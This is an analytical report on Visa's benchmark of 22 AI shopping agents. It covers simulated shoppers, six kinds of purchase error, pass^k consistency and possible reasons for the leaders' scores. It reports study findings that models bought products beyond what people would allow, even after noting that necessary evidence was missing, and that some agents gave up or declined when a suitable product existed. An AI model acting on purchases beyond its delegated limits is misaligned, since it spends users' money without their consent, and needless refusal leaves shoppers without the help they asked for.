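How much the shopper reveals at first is crucial in a test of discovery. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for retail shoppers, using real shopping conversations as the baseline. People stated about three criteria in their first message. As simulated shoppers, Claude Opus 4.8 stated about 4.6 and GPT-5.6 about 1.9. Although both are leading models from the same year, a discovery test would be a good deal easier with Claude Opus 4.8 as the shopper.

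In the earlier example of five requirements, the gap between two agents depends on how many requirements the shopper volunteers. If the shopper volunteers three, an agent with a 97% chance of finding each of the others discovers everything in 94% of runs, and one with a 90% chance does so in 81%. If the shopper volunteers only one, the figures are 89% and 66%. Changing who plays the shopper could therefore widen the gap from 13 points to 23 without any change in the agents. Visa presumably told its shopper what to hold back, but models don't always follow their instructions.

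Pruksachatkun and colleagues also tested whether simulated shoppers follow their brief, by having them accept or reject products that an AI sales agent offered. The best model made the right decision under its brief in 73.1% of conversations, and in 64.7% of those about laptops. The models often accepted products with features that their brief ruled out. In Visa's test the agent makes the purchase, so a lenient shopper would mislead the agent before it buys. Suppose the brief requires HDR10+, but the shopper says that a television without it looks great. The agent would reasonably conclude that HDR10+ isn't needed, and the run would fail because of the shopper's mistake.

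A deeper problem is that Visa ran the test because people often don't know what they want, but the simulated shopper has an exact list of its needs and just hasn't mentioned them. If an agent asks whether it needs HDR10+, it can check the list and say yes. Many real people wouldn't know what HDR10+ is. An agent would get further with them by asking which phone they film their children with, yet the two questions could earn the same credit in the test. Similarly, "is there anything else I should know?" might get an obliging AI shopper to recite the rest of its list, while a real shopper might just say no.

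#### What this means for the ranking

If all 22 models faced the same simulated shopper, an overly helpful shopper could raise every score without changing the ranking. The ranking would be skewed only if the shopper's habits helped some models more than others, as they might with the broad question above.

None of these studies shows how often that happens. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, reporting that success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with people. Nine points is more than Gemini and Muse's 6.7-point lead over the Claude model in third place, and about half their lead over the OpenAI model in sixth. A different shopper could plausibly reorder the top three if it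 affected them unequally, but it seems unlikely to lift the lowest-scoring model, at 28.9%, anywhere near the top.

Careful design can reduce the risk. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a shopping benchmark from September, gave its simulated shopper an explicit plan for what to disclose and when. It tested the shopper on 200 profiles, and three people reviewed a sample of the conversations, partly to check whether the shopper kept its hidden needs hidden. The model used for the shopper scored 0.93 out of 1 for faithfulness to its profile. This shows that a simulated shopper can follow its script well, which is most of what a fair comparison of agents requires, although it doesn't show that the script resembles a real person.

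For that, researchers need recordings of people, including people dealing with a bad assistant. *ConvApparel* (2026) provides recordings of real users shopping for clothes with one good assistant and one deliberately bad one, so that others can test whether a simulated shopper reacts to both as people do. Visa's 22 models ranged from very good to poor, and a simulated shopper that is realistic only with competent agents would misjudge the weaker half.

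Visa has invited the public to try the benchmark, but its announcement describes people taking the test in the agent's role. Checking the simulated shopper would require people to play the shopper. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing this on a small set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. If Visa ran one conversation with a person for each model and scenario, it would need 330, fewer than the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected. That would be too few to tell Gemini, Muse and Claude apart, but enough to show whether the models that question Visa's simulated shopper well also question people well.

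## Choosing a product or declining to buy

An agent that has learned everything about the shopper can still make the wrong decision. The only figure in Visa's announcement that bears directly on this step is that 54% of failed runs ended in a purchase. That is about 229 unjustified purchases (227 to 231, allowing for rounding) among the 424 failures, or 23% of all 990 runs. The other 195 or so failures, about 20% of all runs, ended without a purchase.

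Visa says the unjustified purchases happened either because the product did not meet the requirements the agent had identified or because the agent had not uncovered all the shopper's requirements. Only the first is purely a mistake in choosing. In the second case, the product may still have suited the shopper, so 23% is an upper limit on how often shoppers ended up with something unsuitable.

Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder failed only eight runs each. The average model made 10.4 unjustified purchases and had 8.9 failures without a purchase, so both leaders did better than average on both kinds of failure, no matter how their eight failures were split. The weakest model failed 32 runs, which could have been mostly unjustified purchases or mostly needless refusals.

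### Six ways to get it wrong

The two groups of failures contain at least six different errors. The television examples here are invented.

| Error | Example | Cost to a real shopper |
|---|---|---|
| **Unjustified purchases** | | |
| Buying a product that breaks a known requirement | The shopper's limit is $900, and the agent buys a television for $1,050 | $150 too much, or the trouble of a return |
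| Buying before all requirements are known | The agent never asks about games and buys a television with a slow screen | Nothing if the television happens to suit; otherwise a fault that may only come to light after the return window closes |
| Buying when nothing fits | No television under $900 has Dolby Vision, and the agent buys the closest match | Money spent on a compromise that the shopper never agreed to |
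| **Failures without a purchase** | | |
| Declining when something fits | The agent overlooks HDR10+ in a long specification and reports that nothing is suitable | More searching, or a dearer television from another shop |
| Proposing nothing in time | The agent is still asking about wall brackets when the conversation ends | The time spent answering questions |
| Declining correctly but without full discovery | No television under $900 has HDR10+, so the agent stops without asking about games | Usually very little |

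The errors overlap a little, because buying a product when none fits always breaks some requirement. A tally would need a rule for which error to count that as.

An agent can lose track of a known requirement in several ways. *RealWorldShop* instructs its judge to mark an agent down for forgetting what the shopper said, keeping old candidates after a requirement changes, or making unsupported claims about price or compatibility. An agent would make an unsupported claim if, for example, it assumed a television has Dolby Vision because the brand's other models do. The judge is also told to penalize both recommending too early and asking an impatient shopper too many questions, so an agent can't avoid penalties simply by asking more questions or recommending sooner.

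The last error in the table is strange to penalize. An agent must know every requirement to be sure that a television is suitable, but one unmet requirement is enough to rule it out. If the budget and HDR10+ already exclude everything in the catalogue, asking about games cannot change the answer. The agent isn't guessing, but the run still fails under the wording of Visa's pass rule. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a real case in which an agent turned down a resort's offer because of its cancellation rule, although the resort's website did not make the total cost of a stay clear. Asking about games anyway would be good service, since it could help the shopper look elsewhere, but it isn't needed to prevent lucky guesses.

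In its announcement, Visa does not report how common each error was or how the mix varied between models. Roberts mentions agents that bought the wrong product and agents that failed to suggest anything suitable, but gives no counts. Searches turned up no published breakdown. If Visa's website has a replay of every run, someone could compare the errors at the top and bottom of the ranking by watching the 16 failed runs from Gemini and Muse combined and the 32 from the weakest model.

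### Are the agents too eager to buy?

AI agents may well be biased towards completing a purchase, as some press commentary infers from the 54%, but the figure isn't enough to establish this without the number of scenarios in which declining was the right answer, which the announcement omits.

If every scenario had a suitable product, all 990 runs should have ended in a purchase. At most 795 did (566 passes and 229 failures), so the agents would have been too reluctant to buy, even though most of their failures ended in a purchase. If ten of the 15 scenarios had nothing suitable, only 330 runs should have ended in a purchase, and the agents would probably have bought too often.

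To find where the balance tips, compare two mistakes: purchases in scenarios where nothing fitted (B) and refusals in scenarios where something did (N₁). The agents bought too often overall if B is greater than N₁. The 195 failures without a purchase consist of N₁ plus the failed refusals where nothing fitted (N₀). Adding N₀ to both sides gives:

B + N₀ > N₀ + N₁ = 195

The left side is simply all the failures in scenarios with nothing suitable. So the agents bought too often only if more than 195 of their 424 failures came from those scenarios. Each scenario accounts for 66 runs (22 models, three attempts each), which gives these thresholds:

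| Scenarios with nothing suitable, of 15 | Runs in those scenarios | Failure rate in them above which agents bought too often |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 132 | Impossible |
| 3 | 198 | 98% |
| 5 | 330 | 59% |
| 7 | 462 | 42% |
| 10 | 660 | 30% |

The overall failure rate was 43%. If the agents failed equally often whether or not a suitable product was available, they would have bought too often overall only if nearly half the scenarios or more had nothing suitable. Even that result would describe only the 22 models combined, since models that bought too readily could offset those that declined too readily.

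#### A study of when agents should stop

A more direct test of eagerness keeps the product the same and changes the reasons for buying it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models this way, using the shopping histories of real Amazon and Booking.com customers. The test started with an offer that had everything in its favour, then changed one thing at a time, such as making the sale final or removing the information about the shopper's main concern.

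Fifteen people judged 270 of these cases as if they were the shopper. They could allow the agent to buy automatically, require it to confirm first, or tell it not to buy. In most judgements, they required confirmation. The models often went further than people would allow. They went ahead even when the product was a poor match or when they had themselves reported that necessary evidence was missing.

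Some models do buy too eagerly, but the models differed a lot. When the only change was that the seller had no ratings, two Gemini 2.5 models bought anyway in 23% and 27% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The most eager models bought in 93% to 100% of cases. These Gemini models are older than the one in Visa's test, but their results are at least some evidence of restraint in the same family.

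A model's apparent bias towards buying can also come partly from its instructions. Shimizu and colleagues told the models that the shopper had delegated the purchase, did not want unnecessary interruptions, and would consider the job unfinished if they only recommended a product. When instructed to suggest an option instead, the models stopped at a recommendation. Visa's rule against buying when nothing fits should have discouraged models from buying too readily.

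Visa's scenarios have a right answer by design, but in real shops an agent often can't tell whether a purchase would meet the buyer's instructions. *Get In, Decide, Prove* includes a pilot that fully assessed four large merchants against specific buyers' instructions. The published terms were not enough to confirm in any case that a purchase would comply. In a wider check of 330 online shops, the full price, including all charges, could be worked out at only 18. An agent with a strict budget would have to stop or ask at most of the others, so a habit of buying when in doubt would do more harm in real shops than in a test with complete product listings.

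### What sways a model's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied in isolation how an agent picks a product once it has decided to buy. The researchers built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, with prices, ratings and review counts. The agent had to choose one for a typical person with no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions and randomly changing the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how each one affected the agents' choices.

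| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred columns | Middle two | First | Third and fourth |
| Price rise that a move to the top row would offset | Roughly 100% | Roughly 100% | 17% |
| Chance of choosing a product, initially 10%, after it gains: | | | |
| – an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| – a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| – 0.1 of a star in its rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

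The percentages come from a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product j a score Uⱼ, and the chance of choosing that product is:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(Uₖ) over all eight products

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of the model choosing it by e^1.897, or about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises those odds to 6.7 to 9, a chance of about 43%.

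The models also differed in which brands they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Telling the models to ignore a product's position hardly reduced its effect on their choices.

Visa's television shopper opens with a relative's brand tip, which is a kind of endorsement. Of these three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most easily swayed by an endorsement, yet a later Gemini tied for first in Visa's test. These results conflict less than they seem to because Allouah and colleagues gave the agents no requirements, so badges and ratings were much of the information they had. An agent that knows its shopper needs HDR10+, Dolby Vision and a price under $900 has a better basis for choosing. Badges and positions would mostly sway an agent that had asked the shopper too few questions and was left with several televisions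 that looked equally good.

The preferences are also unstable. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from choosing more often from the bottom row to choosing more often from the top one. Results for a 2025 Gemini are therefore a poor guide to how a product's position on the page affects Gemini 4 Argon's choices.

The same researchers tested whether models obey a single stated requirement, such as a budget, a colour or a brand. The three models in the table almost never failed, so leading models could already follow one simple rule on one page in 2025. The models did worse when they had to notice a small advantage on their own. With eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Visa's scenarios are harder because the requirements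 come out over a conversation and a single product has to meet all of them. The study did not test whether models would decline to buy, because they always had to pick something.

#### Taking the first offer

In another simulation, the Microsoft-led *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents searched for restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers. The agents exchanged messages with other agents representing the businesses, received proposals and paid for orders. The market had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, according to ProPakistani's *Microsoft’s AI Agents Fail at Basic Shopping Tasks in Marketplace Test* (2025).

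Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search worked perfectly, and results got much worse as the market grew.

The equivalent in Visa's test would be an agent that buys the first television it finds with HDR10+ without looking at the rest. When a television has to meet four or five requirements, the first plausible one will often be wrong. But the comparison is loose, because nothing in Visa's description suggests that rival sellers were racing to make offers. And since every model Bansal and colleagues tested had this bias, it could explain why some agents shop better than others only if its strength varies between them.

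### How newer models choose when they know the requirements

*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on the second step. Its agents received the buyer's goals and limits at the start, so they did not have to ask a shopper for them. This is close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which Visa would give each agent the full list of requirements. The ten models it tested are also much newer than those in the 2025 studies.

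Each model did 200 tasks covering many parts of buying and selling, and another 60 with a catalogue of 785,022 listings. The scoring used fixed checks with no AI judge. Whenever a model lost credit on one of the 200 tasks, the researchers identified the main reason. A "choice" error meant the agent broke a requirement or picked an inferior option.

| Model | Tasks with choice as the main error, of 200 | Score on 20 preference tasks | Score with large catalogue |
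|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 100% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 100% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 96.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 21 | 97.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 68.7% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 26 | 61.7% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28 | 80.0% | 56.1% |

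The two Gemini models made the fewest choice errors and were the only ones to get full marks on the preference tasks, in which the agent has to pick what a particular buyer would want. Their lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on choice errors is too small to mean much, but Claude Sonnet 5 made at least three times as many as either Gemini model.

In one of Claude Sonnet 5's errors, the buyer wanted to pay no more than $140 and get a warranty of at least 12 months, and the agent was to put quality first among the products that qualified. Claude found the two that did, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96, but bought the cheaper one. The purchase was within budget and went through, so a test that only checked for a completed purchase would have missed the error. For the steps Claude got right, Fan and colleagues gave it 71% of the credit. Under an all-or-nothing rule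 like Visa's, a choice that ignored a listed requirement would score zero.

Choice errors were the main reason for lost credit in 159 of the 861 tasks that lost any, compared with 314 for missing or incorrect evidence, such as a claim without the right source. But choice errors accounted for 59 of the 104 cases in which the agent got no credit. Evidence was the Gemini models' main weakness. If Visa graded only the requirements and the decision, and not the sources, that weakness would have lowered their scores only slightly unless it led them to a wrong product.

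#### Persistence without eagerness

Fan and colleagues also read the models' responses and noticed that Gemini more often kept going when it could still make progress, while other models sometimes gave up or declined because they were unsure. In tasks with several items, for instance, Gemini kept inspecting listings until it could ask for a quote. The researchers present this as an informal observation and don't identify a cause.

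In Visa's test, such a habit should reduce two of the six errors: declining when a product fits and failing to propose anything in time. When nothing fits, it could backfire if the agent kept going until it bought something, but the unrated-seller result suggests that Gemini models may not do that. Looking at another listing spends none of the shopper's money, so an agent can be persistent about looking and still be careful about paying. If Gemini 4 Argon has both habits, they would help it whether or not a product fits. This is conjecture, because each habit was seen in a different, older Gemini model.

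Muse Wonder's choices are harder to guess. Fan and colleagues tested no Meta model, and the Meta model that Shimizu and colleagues single out is the older Llama 4 Maverick. When information about the shopper's main concern was missing or contradictory, Llama 4 Maverick put a product in the basket, which their usual measure counts as going ahead, in 77% of cases. It went as far as the checkout in only 10%. It was therefore fairly cautious about actually buying, but the model is too old for these results to be much evidence of how Muse Wonder chose a television.

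## Passing once and failing the next time

The three attempts at each scenario show whether an agent that passed once could pass again. All three attempts passed in 113 of the 330 pairs of a model and a scenario, which is the 34.2% all-three rate in Visa's announcement.

If every run had the same 57.2% chance of passing, independently of the others, the rate of three passes in a row would be 0.572³, or 18.7%. The real figure is nearly twice as high because the chances varied. Suppose a model passes 90% of its attempts at an easy scenario and 24% at a hard one. Its average pass rate is 57%, but its chance of three passes in a row is 73% on the easy scenario and 1% on the hard one, an average of 37%.

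Models and scenarios can both differ in this way, but differences between the models' scores explain only a small part of the excess. If each model had the same chance in every scenario, equal to its overall score, the expected all-three rate would be between 21% and 24%, whatever the unpublished scores are. The rest must come from differences between scenarios. Some scenarios may have been hard for every model, or one model may be good at televisions and another at laptops, and the published totals are consistent with both explanations.

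### Systematic and erratic failures

The other 217 pairs contain all 424 failures, about two failures in three attempts each. They also contain 227 passes, which limits how the failures can be arranged:

| Passes in three attempts | As many complete failures as possible | As few as possible | A plausible middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 113 pairs | 113 pairs | 113 pairs |
| Two | 113 | 10 | about 79 |
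| One | 1 | 207 | about 69 |
| None | 103 | 0 | about 69 |

The last column comes from a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the chance of passing varies smoothly from pair to pair.

In at least 114 pairs of model and scenario, over a third of the total, the model passed on some attempts and failed on others. These failures were erratic, since the model was evidently able to pass. But failures also clustered within scenarios. When one attempt failed, each of the other two attempts at that scenario failed between 49% and 73% of the time, compared with 43% for all runs.

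Visa says that models "often failed" when they repeated a scenario they had already passed. The same arithmetic gives a failure rate of 20% to 38% on those repeats, with a middle estimate of 26%.

Some of the systematic failures may come from errors in the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If one of Visa's 15 scenarios had a wrong answer key, that scenario alone could produce 22 complete failures, one for each model.

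### What the leaders' score allows

Neither Visa's announcement nor the articles by Roberts and 蘇 give an all-three rate for any single model, and searches for the leaders' figures found nothing. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each failed eight of 45 runs, so each must have passed between seven and 12 of the 15 scenarios every time. The number would be seven if the eight failures fell in eight different scenarios, and 12 if they fell in only three.

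| | Failures spread out | Failures bunched together |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios passed three times | 7 | 12 |
| Passed twice | 8 | 0 |
| Passed once | 0 | 1 |
| Never passed | 0 | 2 |
| After a pass, share of the other attempts at that scenario that passed | 78% | 97% |
| After a failure, share of the other attempts at that scenario that passed | 100% | 13% |

For somebody making a single purchase, the two columns are equally good, because the agent succeeds 82% of the time in both. The difference matters to a shop that serves many customers with similar needs, or to a user deciding whether to rely on the agent again.

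An agent like the one in the left column can handle every scenario but sometimes fails. A user could run it three times and take the majority result, which would be correct in all 15 scenarios. That would cost three times as much, and the user would have to answer the agent's questions three times.

An agent like the one in the right column almost always succeeds in 12 scenarios and almost always fails in three, so running it again would rarely help. The user would need to know which products not to use it for, which would be fairly easy if the three bad scenarios all involved laptops.

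The true number is probably in between. If the leaders' failures cluster about as much as the models' failures do in general, each leader passed about ten scenarios three times.

Gemini and Muse each passed at least seven scenarios all three times, compared with 5.1 for the average model. But ranking the models by this measure could give a different order from ranking them by pass rate. The Claude model in third place passed between four and 11 scenarios every time, and the OpenAI model in sixth passed between none and nine, so either could have beaten Gemini or Muse. The lowest-scoring model must have trailed both, because its 13 passes are enough for at most four scenarios. Gemini and Muse could also be far apart on this measure, despite their equal pass rates.

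### The general measure, pass^k

Researchers call the chance of passing k attempts in a row pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it because a company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to work every time. If an agent tries each task n times and passes c of those attempts, the estimate is:

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

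C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. For a task with four passes in five attempts, four of the ten ways to pick three attempts contain only passes, so the task contributes 40% to pass^3. With only three attempts, a task contributes 100% if all three passed and 0% otherwise. Visa's all-three rate is therefore pass^3, averaged over the 22 models.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts passes. It suits work such as programming, where a person can test several solutions and keep the one that works. Based on Visa's figures, pass@3 is at least 69%, twice the rate of passing all three attempts. A shopper can't easily benefit from repeated attempts, because the agent may buy the wrong television on the first one.

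In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. Newer models score much higher on many tests, but Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency has improved much less than accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

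Unlike pass^k, their measure of consistency also gives a high score to an agent that fails a task every time. For a task with pass rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the attempts all pass or all fail. A leader with spread-out failures would score 0.53 and have a pass^3 of 47%, while one with bunched failures would score 0.94 and have a pass^3 of 80%.

#### Consistency in late 2026

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) came out three days before Visa's test and closely parallels it. Its agents help patients get care, such as a new walker, by extracting information from insurers, clinics and suppliers. As in Visa's test, an agent passes only if it reaches the right outcome and has permission and evidence for what it does. Fourteen models each tried 47 cases three times.

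*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers could be anxious, annoyed or cheerful, and could leave if the agent wasted their time.

The last column of this table divides the all-three rate by the pass rate. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses this ratio to measure consistency. A value of 1 means the agent never passes a task on one attempt and fails it on another.

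| | Pass rate | All-three rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visa**, all 22 models | 57.2% | 34.2% | 0.60 |
| **Vasudevan and colleagues**, all 14 models | 33.8% | 19.8% | 0.58 |
| – Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 38.3% | 0.73 |
| – Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 27.7% | 0.53 |
| – Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.0% | 31.9% | 0.73 |
| – Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8% | 14.9% | 0.50 |
| **Singh and colleagues**, best model with each simulated customer | | | |
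| – GLM-5.3 | 78.6% | 66.5% | 0.85 |
| – DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 32.2% | 0.58 |

Visa's 22 models were about as consistent as the 14 in the patient-care test. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 had exactly the same pass rate, but Grok passed 18 of the 47 cases every time, while Claude did so for 13. With so few cases, that gap could be partly luck.

In the patient-care test, Muse Spark was among the most consistent models and Gemini 3.7 Flash among the less consistent. They are related to Visa's winners, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, but they are different models, so their results are weak evidence about the winners. The ratio also tends to be higher for models with higher pass rates. If every run were independent and all tasks equally hard, the ratio would equal the pass rate squared, or 0.68 for a model with the leaders' score and 0.09 for one with Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Compared with that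 baseline, Gemini 3.7 Flash was less erratic than its ratio suggests.

### Why the same model gets different results

The first source of variation is the way a model writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

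Zero temperature doesn't remove all the variation. Rabanser and colleagues used it for every model that allowed it and still found inconsistent results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

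The second source is the simulated shopper, which doesn't word its answers the same way each time. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the customer's to one so that the customer's answers would vary. Visa has not said what settings it used.

Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task in five ways that kept its meaning, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and found that the rewording affected some models much more than others. A shopper who says "it needs to work with my son's console" in one run and "my son plays games sometimes" in the next could easily get different televisions from the same agent.

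Changing the model that plays the customer can have a much larger effect. In Singh and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 had an all-three rate of 66.5% when GLM-5.2 played the customer, but only 31.7% on the same tasks when an older Qwen model did. The all-three rate therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated customer.

The third source is the conversation itself, which can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose an agent asks Visa's television shopper who will be using the set. The shopper mentions a child, the agent asks about games, the console comes up, and the run passes. In the next run, the agent asks what the family likes to watch, which is also a sensible question. The conversation turns to films and Dolby Vision, the console never comes up, and the run fails.

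To pass three times, an agent has to avoid such gaps in all three conversations. In the earlier example of five independent requirements, it must make all 15 discoveries. An agent with a 90% chance of making each one would pass all three times in 21% of cases, and one with a 97% chance would do so in 63%.

An experiment by Vasudevan and colleagues suggests that this third source is large. They gave two models a verified route through each case, so the agents didn't have to work out whom to contact and what to ask. One model's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. The starting scores match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. At 97.2%, Muse Spark failed four of 141 runs, so it must have passed at least 43 of the 47 cases all three times, compared with 15 without the route. Sampling was still random, but it rarely led to a failure once the agent knew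 what to do.

Grading could be a fourth source of inconsistent results in Visa's test. An AI judge might accept a borderline exchange in one run and reject a nearly identical one in the next. The agent would look inconsistent even though it had done nearly the same thing both times. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided this problem by grading with ordinary software that follows fixed rules.

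## Possible explanations for the Gemini and Muse lead

Visa does not say why Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder came first. Roberts suggests a reason in passing, writing that it was no surprise the more advanced models did best. Searches found no comment on the ranking from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or any independent researcher. This table lists six possible explanations, starting with the best supported.

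| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better questioning | The lead shrinks if every agent gets the full list of requirements at the start | Strong that the leaders questioned well, weaker that this set them apart |
| Chance | The leaders score lower in a repeat test | Strong, but it explains only part of the lead |
| Training for agent work | Other Gemini and Muse models also do well on agent tasks | Moderate, and all from related models |
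| More spending per run | The leaders cost more than most, and do worse with less reasoning or shorter conversations | Moderate for the 22 models, weak for the leaders |
| Greater general ability | General rankings put the same models first | Mixed, with Muse Wonder as a likely counterexample |
| Test conditions | The order changes with other instructions, tools or shoppers | None for or against |

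Several of these could be true at once, and the two leaders may have reached 37 passes in different ways.

### Better questioning

Gemini and Muse each discovered every requirement in at least 37 of their 45 runs. They were good at asking questions, but other models may have been nearly as good.

If questioning contributed nothing to Gemini and Muse's lead over the average, the 22 models together would have discovered everything the shopper needed as often as the leaders did, in at least 82.2% of runs (814 of 990). Only 566 runs passed, so in at least 248 runs, more than half of the 424 failures, the agent would have had all that information and still made the wrong decision.

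Now suppose that choosing contributed nothing to the lead. The models together would then have made the correct decision in at least 82.2% of the runs in which they found every requirement, so there can have been at most 688 such runs. If each run had five independent requirements, a 93% chance of finding each one would be consistent with that limit, compared with about 96% or more for the leaders.

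The second case is easier to believe because it needs only a small difference in thoroughness. In the first, agents would get about 30% of decisions wrong despite having all the facts. That is also possible, since the models in EComAgentBench failed 40% of the requirements in a profile that nearly all of them had opened. Both steps probably contributed.

### Chance

Luck probably accounts for a quarter to a half of the leaders' 25-point lead over the average. This is a rough estimate from the spread of the scores. The highest and lowest of 22 scores are usually about 3.8 standard deviations apart, so a range of 53.3 points suggests a standard deviation of 14 points. If all the models were equally good, their scores over 45 independent runs each would still have a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

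Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so luck accounts for 7.4² ÷ 14², or 28%, of the variance in the scores. The same share of a high scorer's lead is likely to disappear in a repeat test. Gemini and Muse would then lose about 7 points and score around 75%. If each model's runs are only as informative as 26 independent runs, the two would be expected to lose about 12 points and score about 70%.

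Other explanations therefore have to account for a lead of about 13 to 18 points over the average model, but perhaps not for any lead over the third-place Claude model, which was only three runs behind.

### Training for agent work

Meta's launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), calls the model's performance on "personal and professional agentic tasks" state of the art. It says two features, Active Memory and Active Focus, let the model keep track of what matters to the user and work diligently towards it. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) says these features help agents retain context, recover from mistakes and handle longer tasks.

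Those skills would be useful in Visa's test. An agent that retains context is less likely to forget the shopper's budget, and one that recovers from mistakes can try again after a poor first search instead of reporting that nothing fits. But this is a company's description of its own product, and the launch examples were an insurance claim, a lease and a working app, not shopping.

Muse Spark 1.1, an earlier model, provides better evidence. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, it only tied with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2 on the general Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but it topped two leaderboards for tool use, MCP Atlas and JobBench. Meta disclosed little about how it built the model, though its training emphasised managing context, operating computers and coordinating other agents. Muse Spark 1.1 was therefore better at agent work than its general ability would suggest. If Meta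 trained Muse Wonder similarly, that could help explain its result in Visa's test.

For Google, the evidence comes from other shopping tests:

| Test | Top three | Gemini | Muse | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EComAgentBench, 7 models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | Not tested | Not tested | 1st |
| Agentic Commerce World, 200 tasks, 10 models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2nd and 3rd | Not tested | 6th |
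| Agentic Commerce World, large catalogue, 10 models | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1st and 2nd | Not tested | 8th |
| Visa, 22 models | Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder (tied), a Claude model | 1st (tied) | 1st (tied) | 3rd |

Gemini models did well in every test that included them, and the two in Agentic Commerce World belong to Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line. Fan and colleagues also found that both had fewer complete failures than most models, each scoring zero on only two of the 200 tasks. Muse has no results in these other tests, so nothing confirms its result in Visa's test.

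A brand's rank in one shopping test is a poor guide to its rank in another. Claude's rank varies a lot, probably in part because the researchers tested different Claude models. Opus 4.6 is from Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, while Sonnet 5, which placed sixth and eighth, is from its middle line.

None of this proves that training caused the lead. Researchers could test that by comparing versions of one model with and without the agent training, but only the companies have such versions.

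#### What belongs to the model and what to the product

Visa probably tested Meta's model alone, not the Muse app. Readers could easily confuse the two because Meta also sells a personal agent called Muse, and Roberts's article opens with agents "like Muse or Claude". Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, offered Muse Wonder to developers immediately but said only that it would "soon" power experiences in the app. Visa presumably connected the model to its own catalogue and tools.

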